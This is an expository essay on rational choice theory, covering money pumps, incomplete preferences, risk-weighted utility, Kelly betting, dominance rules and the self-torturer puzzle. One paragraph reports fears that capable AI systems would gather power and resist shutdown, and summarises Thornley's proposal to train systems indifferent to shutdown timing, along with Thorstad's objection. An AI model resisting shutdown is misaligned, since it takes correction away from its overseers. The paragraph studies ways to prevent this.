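Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve trades, losses or strategies. Completeness is one of its axioms, so the theorem can't give the graduate a reason to have complete preferences. Showing that violating the axioms leads to losses requires a money-pump argument, and these arguments have disputable premises, such as Gustafsson's premise about the past.

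The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. Suppose a doctor doesn't know whether her patients have pneumonia or flu, and scores three policies by how well they would work in each case:

| | Pneumonia | Flu |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the drug | 4 | 0 |
| Never give the drug | 0 | 4 |
| Give half a dose | 1 | 1 |

Tossing a coin between the first two policies has an expected score of 2 in both cases, so it dominates the half dose. Whatever the probability of pneumonia, one of the first two policies has an expected score of at least 2, so the half dose is never the best policy. If the half dose scored 3 in both cases, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best policy whenever the probability of pneumonia was between 1/4 and 3/4. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that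 gives every possible case a probability above zero.

The proof assumes that every result already has a score, so the theorem differs from the claim that Thornley denies. To score every result with a single number, the doctor must have complete and transitive preferences over results. If she can't rank a longer life against a less painful one, she can't assign these scores, and the theorem doesn't apply to her.

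### The critics' case

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called its title "straightforwardly wrong" because the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence. That objection is mostly about terminology. The commenter's more serious objection is that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other arguments that incoherent agents lose out.

Completeness is also less demanding than it sounds. Gustafsson argues that a person needs only a method for ranking any two options she comes to compare, not an existing opinion on every possible pair, which nobody has. A calculator can likewise add any two numbers without storing all the sums. This is a good answer for pairs she hasn't thought about, but it doesn't help the graduate, who has compared law with music as carefully as she can and still has no ranking.

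Another critic tried to supply the missing theorem. The critic argued that avoiding losses like the professor's requires transitive preferences. It also requires complete ones, because if an agent leaves two options unranked, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps him complete a cycle of trades. Given transitivity and completeness, the critic concluded, the complete class theorem yields an expected-utility representation.

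Thornley answered that the agent's policy blocks the trades across gaps, and that losses like the professor's rule out only circles of strict preferences. Transitivity requires more than the absence of such circles. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste has no such circle, but her preferences are still intransitive.

A different money pump works against some people like her. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C, she pays $1 for B and another $1 for A. She then trades A for C and $1, which leaves her $1 poorer than when she started. Thornley accepted this example but pointed out that it depends on her indifference. If she has a gap between A and C instead, she needn't accept the last trade for an extra dollar, and the policy forbids it because she would end up with less than the C she gave up at the start. Gustafsson's own pumps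 for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to a person who may leave options unranked either.

The critics' best point is that an agent with a memory and this policy may come to choose as if its preferences were complete. After giving up A for B, the graduate will reliably choose B over A-minus, as if she preferred it. The more options she turns down, the fewer gaps in her preferences will show in her choices. Thornley agrees that this can happen, but says that she must first turn down a wide enough range of options, which may take a very long time.

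According to Petersen, if no new options appear as the agent makes its choices, none of the gaps in its preferences close. If new ones do appear, the number of mutually unranked options limits how complete its preferences can become, and some sets of options stay unranked however many choices it faces. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water.

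The difference can also show in what people will pay for better odds. Thornley imagines an ice-cream shop where a wheel determines which flavour each customer gets, and the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. Customers with no preference among the flavours will keep their dollar. Similarly, the graduate may refuse A-minus because she remembers A, yet be unwilling to pay anything for a better chance of music.

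Like other forms of resolute choice, the policy has practical drawbacks. Thornley agreed with a critic that he had replaced one assumption about preferences with several about memory, knowledge and planning. But these drawbacks give the graduate no reason to think that she really prefers law to music or music to law.

The dispute arose among people trying to predict how advanced AI would behave. They expected developers to train away self-defeating choices, which would leave capable systems maximizing expected utility, and they feared that such systems would gather power and resist shutdown. Thornley now holds that money pumps give a system no reason to complete its preferences, because developers can train it to make a plan and stick to it, whether or not philosophers consider that rational. He proposes to use gaps in preferences for safety, by training systems to have no preference between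 earlier and later shutdown. Under some further conditions, such a system would act like an expected-utility maximizer that was certain it couldn't affect when it would be shut down. The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the prediction. He notes that nobody has found a pump with a guaranteed loss for violations of continuity, and argues that a system would probably have to give up more than it gained to protect itself completely from pumps. He expects training to push systems towards maximizing expected utility, but not necessarily very close to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's proposal makes systems less useful. In one game, a player collects coins for two moves, or for five if it presses a button. A system with no preference about the game's length presses the button only about half the time, so it collects fewer coins on average than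 an ordinary system. A user who wants coins is worse off, but the system hasn't failed by its own goal, which leaves long and short games unranked.

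## Decision theories that allow more attitudes to risk

Unlike the graduate, who satisfies independence but gives up completeness, the person who makes Allais's choices may rank every lottery but violate independence. Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility theory for people like him. It keeps utilities and probabilities and adds a function that determines how much the better possibilities count.

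### Weighting each improvement

We can calculate an ordinary expected utility by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by its probability. Suppose a ticket pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼, and that utility equals dollars. The holder is sure of $1, with a ½ chance of at least $1 more and a ¼ chance of a further $2. The expected utility is 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2, or 2.

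Buchak's formula replaces each of these probabilities p with r(p), where r is the agent's risk function. If the utilities from worst to best are u₁ to uₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where Pⱼ is the probability of getting uⱼ or better. The function r never falls as p rises, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the ticket is worth 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2, or 1.375.

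Someone with the risk function p² values a lottery at the average utility of the *worse* of two independent plays, because the chance that both plays reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does. The worse of two coin flips for $100 pays $100 a quarter of the time, so she values one flip at $25. Someone whose r is 0 for every p below 1 considers only the worst outcome, and someone whose r is 1 for every p above 0 considers only the best.

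Now give nothing, $1 million and $5 million utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and apply r(p) = p² to the Allais choices:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: sure million | 1 | 1 |
| First choice: gamble | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| Second choice: 11% of $1m | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| Second choice: 10% of $5m | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

This agent takes the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second, as most people do. An expected-utility maximizer with the same utilities would take the gamble in the first choice, since its expected utility is 1.09. The two agents differ because r is steep near certainty. Raising a probability from 99% to 100% increases r by 0.0199, while raising it from 10% to 11% increases r by only 0.0021.

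The economist John Quiggin proposed a formula of this kind in 1982. Buchak's version separates the agent's beliefs from the agent's attitude to risk. She gives axioms under which the agent's preferences determine both, along with a utility function that is unique up to the choice of scale. If r is strictly increasing, the agent never prefers a lottery to one that stochastically dominates it.

### Ends, beliefs and a third thing

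Buchak regards this as a theory of instrumental rationality. Utilities represent how much an agent wants each end, and probabilities represent her beliefs about what each act will lead to. The risk function represents how much of a guarantee she is willing to give up for a chance of something better. Buchak considers this a further question about means, which the agent answers for herself. The risk function represents neither a belief that things will go badly nor a desire to avoid risk for its own sake.

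Buchak argues that defenders of expected utility theory need to justify judging gambles by their average utility, and that the theory misdescribes cautious people. She cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich she was. If she maximizes expected utility, she must also refuse a flip between losing $1,000 and gaining *any* sum, even a billion dollars. Her utility function has to flatten so quickly to explain the first refusal that large gains add almost no utility.

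Risk-weighted utility avoids this. Someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally gives the first flip a value of −100 + ¼ × 210, or −$47.50, so she refuses it. She accepts the second if the possible gain exceeds $3,000, which is still very cautious but not absurd.

### Counting risk as part of the outcome

Richard Pettigrew agrees that such preferences can be rational but thinks expected utility can represent them. In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), he assigns utilities to an outcome together with the act that produced it, such as "£50 from the safe option". In Buchak's formula, each outcome contributes its probability times its utility times a factor that depends on r and on the outcome's rank. Pettigrew gets the same total by treating this factor as an adjustment to the utility, whereas Buchak treats it as an adjustment to the probability.

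Suppose an act has outcomes with utilities 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities 30%, 30% and 40%. With r(p) = p², the factors are 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4. Multiplying each utility by its factor gives new utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4. Their probability-weighted average is 4.14, which is also the act's risk-weighted utility.

Unlike unrestricted redescription, Pettigrew's version rules out some preferences. His new utilities must follow from r and from the utility of getting each outcome for certain, so his version fits exactly the preferences that Buchak's theory permits. Unless it is rational to care about an act's risk, it breaks Broome's rule against distinguishing two outcomes when nobody could rationally prefer one to the other. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects such rules because a person can prefer one outcome to another even if rationality requires indifference.

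Buchak also objected that an outcome paired with an act mixes end and means, so an agent who values such pairs isn't simply taking means to her ends. Pettigrew replies, drawing on Bernard Williams, that a person may reasonably think it worse to kill someone herself than for someone else to kill that person. If how an outcome comes about can matter there, Pettigrew sees no reason why it can't matter when the act is a risky bet.

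In her later reply, Buchak grants that Pettigrew's utilities are consistent, which she had doubted was possible, but argues that they don't correspond to anything in the agent's preferences. In the example, the worst outcome gets 5.1 and the best gets 2.4. If we subtract 3 from each of the original utilities, which changes only the zero point of the scale, Pettigrew's utilities become 0, 2.2 and 1.2. The best outcome now ranks above the worst, although the agent's preferences between acts are the same. Pettigrew could choose a zero point by convention, but nothing about the agent would favour one zero point over another, so his utilities reproduce the agent's choices without helping to explain them.

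Pettigrew also argues that agents *should* maximize expected utility. The argument treats the value of an act as an estimate of how it will turn out. For example, suppose a bet on heads and a bet on tails of a fair coin are each worth 100 if they win and 0 if they lose. An expected-utility maximizer values both at 50, and someone with r(p) = p² values both at 25. However the coin lands, one bet will be worth 100 and the other 0. The first person is off by 50 on each, and the second by 75 on one and 25 on the other. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second, so the first is certain to be more accurate.

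Buchak answers that an agent needs values for ranking her acts, not for forecasting their results. The less accurate estimates don't lead anyone to choose a dominated act. But she accepts that her theory can't treat agents as trying to estimate accurately, and she considers this a disadvantage.

The disagreement about redescription matters less than it might seem for someone with no utility function for money. Pettigrew and Buchak disagree about how to represent risk-weighted preferences, but both think a person with them can be rational.

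### One bet and a hundred

Risk-weighted utility can also make sense of Samuelson's lunch colleague, who refused a coin toss for $200 against $100 but would have taken a hundred of them. Expected utility theory rules this out for anyone who would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth he might reach. If the colleague values each dollar equally and has r(p) = p², his values are:

| Number of bets | Expected gain | Risk-weighted value |
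|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.40 |
| 100 | $5,000 | about $4,155 |

He refuses one bet or two and accepts three or more. The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the typical deviation from it grows only with the square root of that number. His deduction for risk depends on the deviation, so it becomes small compared with the gain.

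Samuelson thought the colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss. Its owners become safer only if they share the risk with more people. The colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1, which would have been safer than one bet of $200 against $100. On Buchak's theory, his original request makes sense too, because he can prefer the larger gamble's overall distribution of outcomes.

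*Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) turns this success into an objection. People repeatedly face risky choices, such as whether to take a reliable route to work or a faster but less reliable one, whether to order a safe lunch or an adventurous one, and how much of their savings to keep in stocks. Thoma argues that someone with a risk-weighted utility who considers all these choices together should treat small gambles almost exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would. The colleague should then accept the single bet after all, because it is one of many gambles in his life.

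Her argument depends on two assumptions, one of which is resolute choice. If the colleague instead predicts his later choices, Samuelson's reasoning back from the last bet applies to him. He refuses every bet and gives up an almost certain profit, although he would pay up to $4,155 to be bound to accept them all. Thoma adds that if he never knows which bet will be the last, this reasoning cannot start, and even someone who predicts his own choices may accept the bets.

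The other assumption, which Thoma takes from Savage and the philosopher James Joyce, is that we can simplify how we frame a decision only if we have reason to think we would choose the same way with everything relevant in view. The colleague can't think this about the single bet, because he knows that adding more bets would change his mind.

A defender of Buchak could drop one of these assumptions, but Thoma thinks the theory would then lose its point. The risk function was supposed to describe a steady disposition somewhere between prudence and boldness. But if the colleague may group his bets however he likes, he will refuse them all when he considers them in pairs and accept them all when he considers them in threes. His risk function is then of little use to us in predicting his choices, or to him in making them.

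### Long odds, high stakes and last chances

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, defends theories like Buchak's. He proves that if one option has a strictly higher expected value than another and r is continuous, someone who faces the choice enough times will prefer to take the first option every time. But that may require more repetitions than fit in a lifetime.

Suppose a donor can spend $50 on surgery that is certain to cure one person of blindness, or on lobbying that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. Lobbying has the higher expected value, 1.01 cures against 1. With the risk function r(p) = p², lobbying becomes the better plan only after about 320,000 repetitions, not 11 as Wilkinson says. Eleven donations to lobbying have about a 10% chance of curing anyone, and squaring that chance makes the plan worth about 1.1 cures, against 11 for surgery. Someone who gave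 every week for 80 years would make only about 4,000 donations, so the correction strengthens Wilkinson's case.

Large independent risks elsewhere in the donor's life would have a similar effect to repetition, so she may not need 320,000 donations. But those risks would have to be large compared with 101 cures, so minor everyday risks wouldn't be enough.

If two options have the same expected value, the theories can still disagree however many times the choice is repeated. Someone with r(p) = p² prefers a sure $1 to a coin flip for $2, and a sure $100 to a hundred such flips. Rare decisions with very high stakes are another exception. Wilkinson mentions Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and Norman Borlaug's decision to research new breeds of wheat. However many ordinary gambles someone faces, a decision can be so large that those gambles hardly affect it. Someone who isn't resolute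 will also treat the last choice of her life in isolation, because nothing comes after it.

Wilkinson adds that a person who wants to be a little cautious in each of thousands of decisions can adopt a more cautious risk function. This works less well for bets as favourable as the colleague's. To refuse a hundred of them taken together, he would need a risk function of roughly p to the power 1,500, which in a one-off choice would give a 99.9% chance of a prize only about a fifth of the weight of a certainty. Hardly anyone who turns down a $100 bet is that afraid of risk.

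So Thoma seems right about the small, favourable bets that make up much of the everyday case for Buchak's theory. The Allais choices support the theory better, because they involve millions of dollars and few people face enough other risks of that size for the sure million to lose its appeal.

### When gains multiply

In these arguments about repetition, the gains from each bet are added together. A Kelly bettor reinvests her winnings, so her results multiply, and a long series of bets has a different effect.

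Someone who values each dollar equally and has r(p) = p² gives heads a weight of 0.36 when offered a single toss of the 60% coin at even money, so she stakes nothing. An expected-utility maximizer who also values each dollar equally stakes everything, whether on one toss or a thousand. If gains added up instead of compounding, the first person would come to agree with the maximizer over a long series. But staking everything on each of n tosses multiplies her money by 2ⁿ with probability 0.6ⁿ. She values this plan at (0.6²)ⁿ × 2ⁿ, or 0.72ⁿ times her money, which shrinks towards zero as n increases, even though her mean wealth grows as 1.2ⁿ.

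If she has to choose one fraction for a very long series, she does best with about 38%, nearly twice the Kelly stake. She values a plan at the average of the worse of two independent runs. If these runs end with wealth V and V′, the worse one is at most √(V × V′). Because the runs are independent, the average of this limit is the square of the average of √V. In a long series, the value of a stake like hers grows at the same rate as the average of this limit, so she chooses the stake that maximizes the average of √V, as Tom, Samuelson's bold investor, does. Her value for the plan then grows by about 4% a toss, compared with 3% for full Kelly and 1.8% for half Kelly. She is much bolder over the long series than she was about a single toss, but never as bold as the person who stakes everything.

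The result changes if her utility is the logarithm of wealth. The gains in utility then add up, even though the gains in money multiply, so Thoma's argument applies. Suppose she again has r(p) = p² and must settle on one fraction for the whole series:

| Number of tosses | Best stake |
|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | nothing |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 14.5% |
| 1,000 | about 18% |

As the series gets longer, her stake approaches the full Kelly stake of 20%. Half Kelly is right for her if she plans for about 30 tosses, because that isn't enough tosses to average out the luck. Someone else might prefer the same stake because she distrusts the long run.

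The half-Kelly gambler has a rule for single bets instead. With logarithmic utility, the best stake on one even-money bet is 2r(p) − 1. Setting this equal to half the Kelly stake gives

r(p) = ¼ + p/2

for every chance of winning from one half up to, but not including, certainty. This function rises from ½ to almost ¾ and then jumps to 1 when a win is certain. Buchak's theory allows such jumps. So although no utility function fits the gambler's even-money stakes, a utility function together with a risk function does. The theory also makes her stake everything on a sure win, which is the correction her rule needed anyway.

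The fit has two problems. Because of the jump, any chance of losing, even one in a million, gets a weight of at least a quarter, which is a strange attitude for someone who wants growth without frightening swings. The function also matches half Kelly only at even money. At odds of two to one and a 60% chance of winning, half Kelly is 20% of wealth, which requires r(0.6) to be about 0.47, but at even money r(0.6) has to be 0.55. So with logarithmic utility, no single risk function reproduces half Kelly at all odds.

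### Avoiding only dominated options

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) defends a much simpler theory: an option is rational if and only if no other available option stochastically dominates it. Almost everyone agrees that choosing a dominated option is irrational, but Tarsney makes the unusual claim that rationality requires nothing more than avoiding such options.

For a single choice between two lotteries, A and B, Tarsney's rule is exactly as permissive as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because some increasing utility function favours A over B whenever B doesn't dominate A. His rule is more permissive across several choices, since it doesn't require one utility function to fit them all, as the axioms do. He can therefore accept the usual Allais answers, the entrepreneur's limit on ruin, and half-Kelly betting whenever a win isn't certain.

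The rule looks far too permissive because it seems to let someone choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney replies that people are usually very uncertain about things their choice doesn't affect, and that this background uncertainty can make one option dominate another.

Samuelson's coin toss is a small example. Suppose the bettor's other wealth may turn out higher or lower than she expects, in steps of $100, and each step further away is 90% as likely as the one before. The standard deviation is then about $1,340. Whatever target she has for her total wealth, taking the bet helps her reach it if she would otherwise fall $100 or $200 short and she wins the toss. It hurts if she would otherwise hit the target exactly and she loses. If the target is at or below her expected wealth, being $100 short is 0.9 times as likely as hitting it exactly, and being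 $200 short is 0.81 times as likely. Together they are 1.71 times as likely, so the bet is more likely to help than to hurt. If the target is above her expected wealth, the bet's advantage is even greater.

| Chance of ending with at least | If she refuses | If she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 less than expected | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| what she expected | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| $2,000 more than expected | 6.4% | 6.8% |

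Accepting gives her a better chance of reaching every target, so refusing is irrational on Tarsney's theory. With less background uncertainty, accepting could lower her chance of reaching some targets. If each step were only half as likely as the one before, she would be 0.75 times as likely to fall $100 or $200 short of a low target as to hit it exactly, so the bet would reduce her chance of reaching it.

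Tarsney shows how closely the rule can follow expected value. In one of his cases, an act has a 50% chance of causing one death and a chance p of saving two lives. It saves lives on average if p is above 0.25. If the agent is 95% sure that the background value lies within a range of 1,000 lives, the act dominates doing nothing when p is above about 0.2523. More generally, any option with a higher expected value becomes dominant if the background uncertainty is large enough and very large deviations aren't too rare.

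The rule doesn't follow expected value when an act's expected value depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Suppose the act still has a 50% chance of causing one death, but now has a one-in-two-million chance of saving two million lives. The possibility of saving those lives can't raise the chance of reaching any level by more than one in two million, while the risk of a death lowers the chance of reaching a typical level by about one in 670. The act no longer dominates, so the agent may refuse it. Tarsney sees this as an advantage over maximizing expected value, which he thinks makes people give up too much for remote chances.

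In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024) work out what this means for money. Consider a coin flip between winning $11 and losing $10. Accepting it is dominant for anyone whose other wealth has a standard deviation of at least $156 or $200, depending on the shape of the distribution. For a flip between winning $550 and losing $500, the figures are about $7,800 and $10,000. An investor with $100,000 in a stock index fund faces a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. Yet in a survey they cite, 71% of a US bank's clients turned down a hypothetical $550 flip, although their median wealth was over $10 million.

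This supports Thoma's conclusion without assuming resolute choice. Risk-weighted utility respects stochastic dominance if r is strictly increasing, so someone who takes her background risk into account must accept these bets, however risk-averse her risk function is. People who refuse them must be treating each bet in isolation. The result depends on how likely extreme background losses are. Under a normal distribution they are too rare for the result to hold, unless something such as bankruptcy law limits how far a person's wealth can fall.

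Whether someone should accept a coin toss depends on unrelated uncertainty. This may seem odd, but less so if she cares about her total wealth, because then she never really faces the bet by itself. A more serious problem is that a series of undominated choices can add up to a dominated plan. The entrepreneur who paid $9,000 to stop a broker from making an offer chose an undominated option at each step, given what she predicted she would do later. Tarsney's rule protects her from this only if she applies it to whole plans and keeps to the one she picks.

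Without background uncertainty, Tarsney's rule permits every stake on heads in a toss of the 60% coin, including full Kelly and half Kelly. A larger stake leaves the bettor with more money after heads but less after tails, so no stake dominates another.

With background uncertainty, whether one stake dominates another depends on how the bet combines with the rest of the gambler's wealth. Suppose she has $1,000 to bet with, and her other wealth is independent of the coin and is added to the result. If that other wealth has a standard deviation of $7,000 and the exponential tails that Tarsney uses, staking the whole $1,000 dominates both the $200 Kelly stake and the $100 half-Kelly stake. This agrees with the earlier argument that young professionals with good earnings ahead should bet more than the Kelly stake for their current savings.

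But suppose later investments will multiply whatever she has after the toss. The logarithm of her final wealth is then the logarithm of her wealth after the toss plus an independent background term. Since more wealth always means a higher logarithm, one stake dominates another in dollars exactly when it does so in logarithms. The Kelly stake has the highest expected logarithm, so with enough uncertainty in the background term it dominates any other given stake. For full Kelly to dominate half Kelly on a single toss, however, with the same exponential tails, the background term needs a standard deviation of more than 4. A change of 4 in the logarithm multiplies or divides wealth by about 55. A hundred further tosses at the Kelly stake produce a standard deviation of only about 2. Few gamblers face as much uncertainty about their later returns as dominance requires, so Tarsney's rule will normally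 let her choose either stake.

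## Pursuing an end without ranking every outcome

Buchak and Tarsney permit more than expected utility theory does, but they still judge an act by the lottery it gives the agent. An older tradition looks instead to the agent's purpose in acting. On this view, a person can take suitable means to her ends without ranking every possible outcome. Sergio Tenenbaum's *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023) summarizes a theory built on this idea.

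Sergio Tenenbaum's "extended theory of rationality" starts from actions already under way, such as baking a cake. Someone pursuing an end must take means that she knows are together sufficient for it. If she realizes she can't achieve all her ends, she must give up or change at least one. For example, a keen singer who takes up marathon running may find she can't do both as much as possible. She must then scale back at least one, but under the theory she may choose which.

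For Tenenbaum, ends come first, and a person has preferences where her ends supply them. A person building a house prefers bricks to straw because bricks make a better house. But her ends may not settle whether a life with 3,182 novels and slightly less work is better than one with 3,181 novels and slightly more. The graduate's defenders allow unranked options, but Tenenbaum doesn't think this helps, because he thinks preferences are the wrong place to start.

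### Ends that leave success open

Suppose someone stops halfway through baking a cake to listen to the radio. She hasn't decided exactly how good the cake must be or when it must be ready. Another second of radio never makes the difference between an acceptable cake and a failed one, so at every moment she prefers to keep listening. If she always acts on that preference, she will never finish the cake.

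Tenenbaum concludes that she is permitted to go back to baking even when she would rather listen, and that she must use this permission often enough to finish the cake. She does not have to use it at any particular moment. She can therefore fail to take sufficient means over the whole afternoon without choosing irrationally at any one moment. The same is true of someone who never finishes a book because each day there was something better to do.

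Tenenbaum thinks that in cases like this there is no best option to find, since one more second of radio would always be slightly better. Settling for "good enough" would then not be a shortcut for people who can't work out the best option, as many economists treat it.

The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that it would be strange for a writer to aim for some vague level of sufficiency. It treats ends such as avoiding pain as matters of degree. Every lost hour might then make the book very slightly worse, and at some point the loss would outweigh the pleasure of another hour off.

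### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn devised a case that sharpens this disagreement. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (2012), a man wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. In Tenenbaum's version, he receives $100,000 each time he moves up a setting, and he can never move back down. At every setting he would rather take another $100,000 than stop. But at setting 1,000 he has $100 million and is in agony, and he would give all the money back to return to 0.

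If he acts on his preference at each step, he goes all the way to 1,000. His preferences go in a circle, so no utility function can represent them.

A defender of expected utility can answer that at least one of the man's preferences is a mistake. If a thousand increases in pain are together worse for him than losing $100 million, then at least one of them is worse than losing $100,000. Suppose, for example, that the pain at setting n is as bad for him as losing $200 × n². Moving from 249 to 250 is then as bad as losing $99,800, and moving from 250 to 251 is as bad as losing $100,200, so he should stop at 250.

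Tenenbaum and Raffman reject this answer in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. Tenenbaum gives the example of someone whose back pain is already as bad as one of the settings. She can earn $100,000 by joining a trial of a cosmetic that will raise her pain to the next setting. She won't notice the difference, and she could finally afford a new kitchen. If her pain is equivalent to setting 250 and she values pain and money as above, the utility function implies that she should refuse. Tenenbaum thinks calling her irrational for accepting is completely unwarranted. He thinks the self-torturer may refuse the same trade because for him it is part of a series that threatens his end of living a relatively pain-free life.

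The example is somewhat persuasive, but a defender of expected utility can reply that differences too small to feel must matter, since enough of them add up to agony. The practical disagreement is also small. With the costs above, stopping 20 settings too early or too late is as bad as losing $80,000, which is less than a single payment. Both sides can tell him to stop somewhere in the middle, though they disagree about whether one setting is exactly right.

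In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that vague projects can't justify revising the standard theory if they merely give rise to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. He thinks Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument fails even for the self-torturer. Tenenbaum replies that the puzzle doesn't depend on vague boundaries, since one can construct a similar case from repeated gambles.

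Quinn's own solution was for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. White (2017) describes this as the most common approach, but considers both it and Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution incomplete. Michael Bratman, who defends a version of it, suggests that if the man abandons his plan to stop at 25, he can expect to slide to 1,000. Tenenbaum asks why he should expect that. If he can trust himself to stop at 30, going past 25 does him no harm. Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, answers that even a significant risk of sliding would be a good reason to stop at 25. This seems right, but it makes the plan a safeguard for people who don't fully trust themselves.

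### Good enough, or the best category available

In *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, Chrisoula Andreou (2023) agrees with Tenenbaum that the self-torturer's preferences may go in a circle without being irrational. But she thinks he shouldn't settle for a satisfactory result if a great one is available. Besides comparing settings with each other, he can judge each one as terrible, bad, satisfactory, good or great. Setting 0 might be satisfactory because he is poor but free of pain, and setting 20 might be great. As the pain grows, the settings become satisfactory again, then bad, then terrible. Since there are only a few categories, one of them is the highest he can reach, even though for each setting in it there is another he prefers. Andreou says that he must stop at a setting that falls squarely within that category.

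| How he chooses | Where he stops |
|---|---|
| By his preference at each step | At 1,000 |
| By a utility function | At one exact setting (250 with the costs above) |
| By Quinn's method | Where his plan says |
| By Tenenbaum's theory | At any setting with clearly enough money and little enough pain |
| By Andreou's theory | At any setting squarely in the highest category he can reach |

Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, doubts that people can sort the options this way when two ends conflict. A person can judge that a sum of money is significant or a pain is slight, but Tenenbaum doesn't see what would make the combination "great". He allows that the two accounts may differ only in wording. If the man has decided he wants a significant amount of money and no more than a little pain, Tenenbaum also requires him to move up from 0.

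Tenenbaum and Andreou disagree more clearly about waste. Larry can't rank being a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home father. He spends $200 on a ball and net, changes his mind ten minutes later, and spends another $200 on an instructional DVD for fathers. Tenenbaum thinks Larry isn't irrational unless he changes his mind so often that he no longer has enough money. Andreou thinks he has already made a mistake, because he could have had the same life with $200 more. Her verdict is more convincing, because Larry wants money for his other ends and gained nothing by wasting it.

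Andreou also questions whether someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. She argues that someone who never gets round to writing his book may be frittering away his life on a particular afternoon, just as someone can be crossing a street before reaching the other side. Tenenbaum replies that frittering away a life is more like killing someone, because nobody was killing the victim if he survives. If the writer later starts using his time well, he wasn't frittering away his life that afternoon. Both agree that one can't judge the writer's rationality just by adding up verdicts on his momentary choices.

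### Whether one number can measure a means

In *Expectational v. Instrumental Reasoning* (*Diametros*, 2017), the philosopher Mariam Thalos calls expected utility theory too "ham-fisted" to be a theory of instrumental rationality. She says the same of theories like Buchak's, which also reduce a gamble to a single number. A person choosing a means needs to know how the whole range of results relates to her goal, how often she can take the gamble, and how it fits with her other decisions.

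Thalos compares two games that each cost 50 cents to play and pay $1 on average. The steady game pays either 60 cents or $1.60, so the player always makes a profit. The risky game pays $9 a tenth of the time, $1 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. Someone with $500 can play the risky game 1,000 times, and her chance of losing money overall is less than one in a million. If the costs and payoffs are 100 times larger, she can play only ten times, and her chance of losing money overall is about 35%. If they are 1,000 times larger, she can play only once, and she has an 80% chance of losing everything.

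Thalos thinks that preferring the steady game when the stakes are high reflects more than a taste for safety. With $500, the player can double her money by playing the 50-cent version of the risky game, but she has too little capital to do the same with the $500 version. On this view, an average deserves full weight only if the person will play often enough to get results close to it.

The example assumes that utility is proportional to money, so it counts only against maximizing expected money. Someone for whom each extra dollar matters less than the last would also strongly prefer the steady game for a single play, and would hardly care which game she played if she were to play it 1,000 times.

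Thalos also defends Samuelson's lunch colleague, who refused one bet but wanted a hundred of them. She argues that Samuelson's proof fails if the colleague commits to all hundred, because it assumes he could stop along the way. But the proof works without that assumption. If he would refuse the last bet at any level of wealth, including it makes the whole series worse for him, even if he has committed to all hundred. To defend the colleague, Thalos has to reject expected utility itself. Her stronger point is that these theories give no rule for when to treat several decisions as one, a question on which Thoma and Buchak's defenders also disagree.

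Thalos thinks small chances need similar care. A lottery ticket is a poor means to wealth, but buying one needn't be irrational, and someone who has bought 100 can sensibly decide that's enough. If a ticket would take the buyer's last dollar, it isn't a means to wealth at all. Thalos compares such a gamble to driving in a screw with a hammer, which may work by luck but has a fair chance of ruining the job. For the same reason, she rejects gambling with the lives of one's children, since a parent who loses can't play again to make up for it. Her test is whether the chance of disaster is small or negligible *for the goal in question*. She doesn't say how small it must be, so a person would still have to set something like the entrepreneur's limit on ruin.

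### Intentions without action, and means that may fail

Tenenbaum's theory applies to ends that someone is already pursuing. In *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, Brunero describes a swimmer who intends to race tomorrow and knows that he must register online. Registration is about to close, but he doesn't intend to register. He seems irrational, although he hasn't yet done anything towards swimming in the race.

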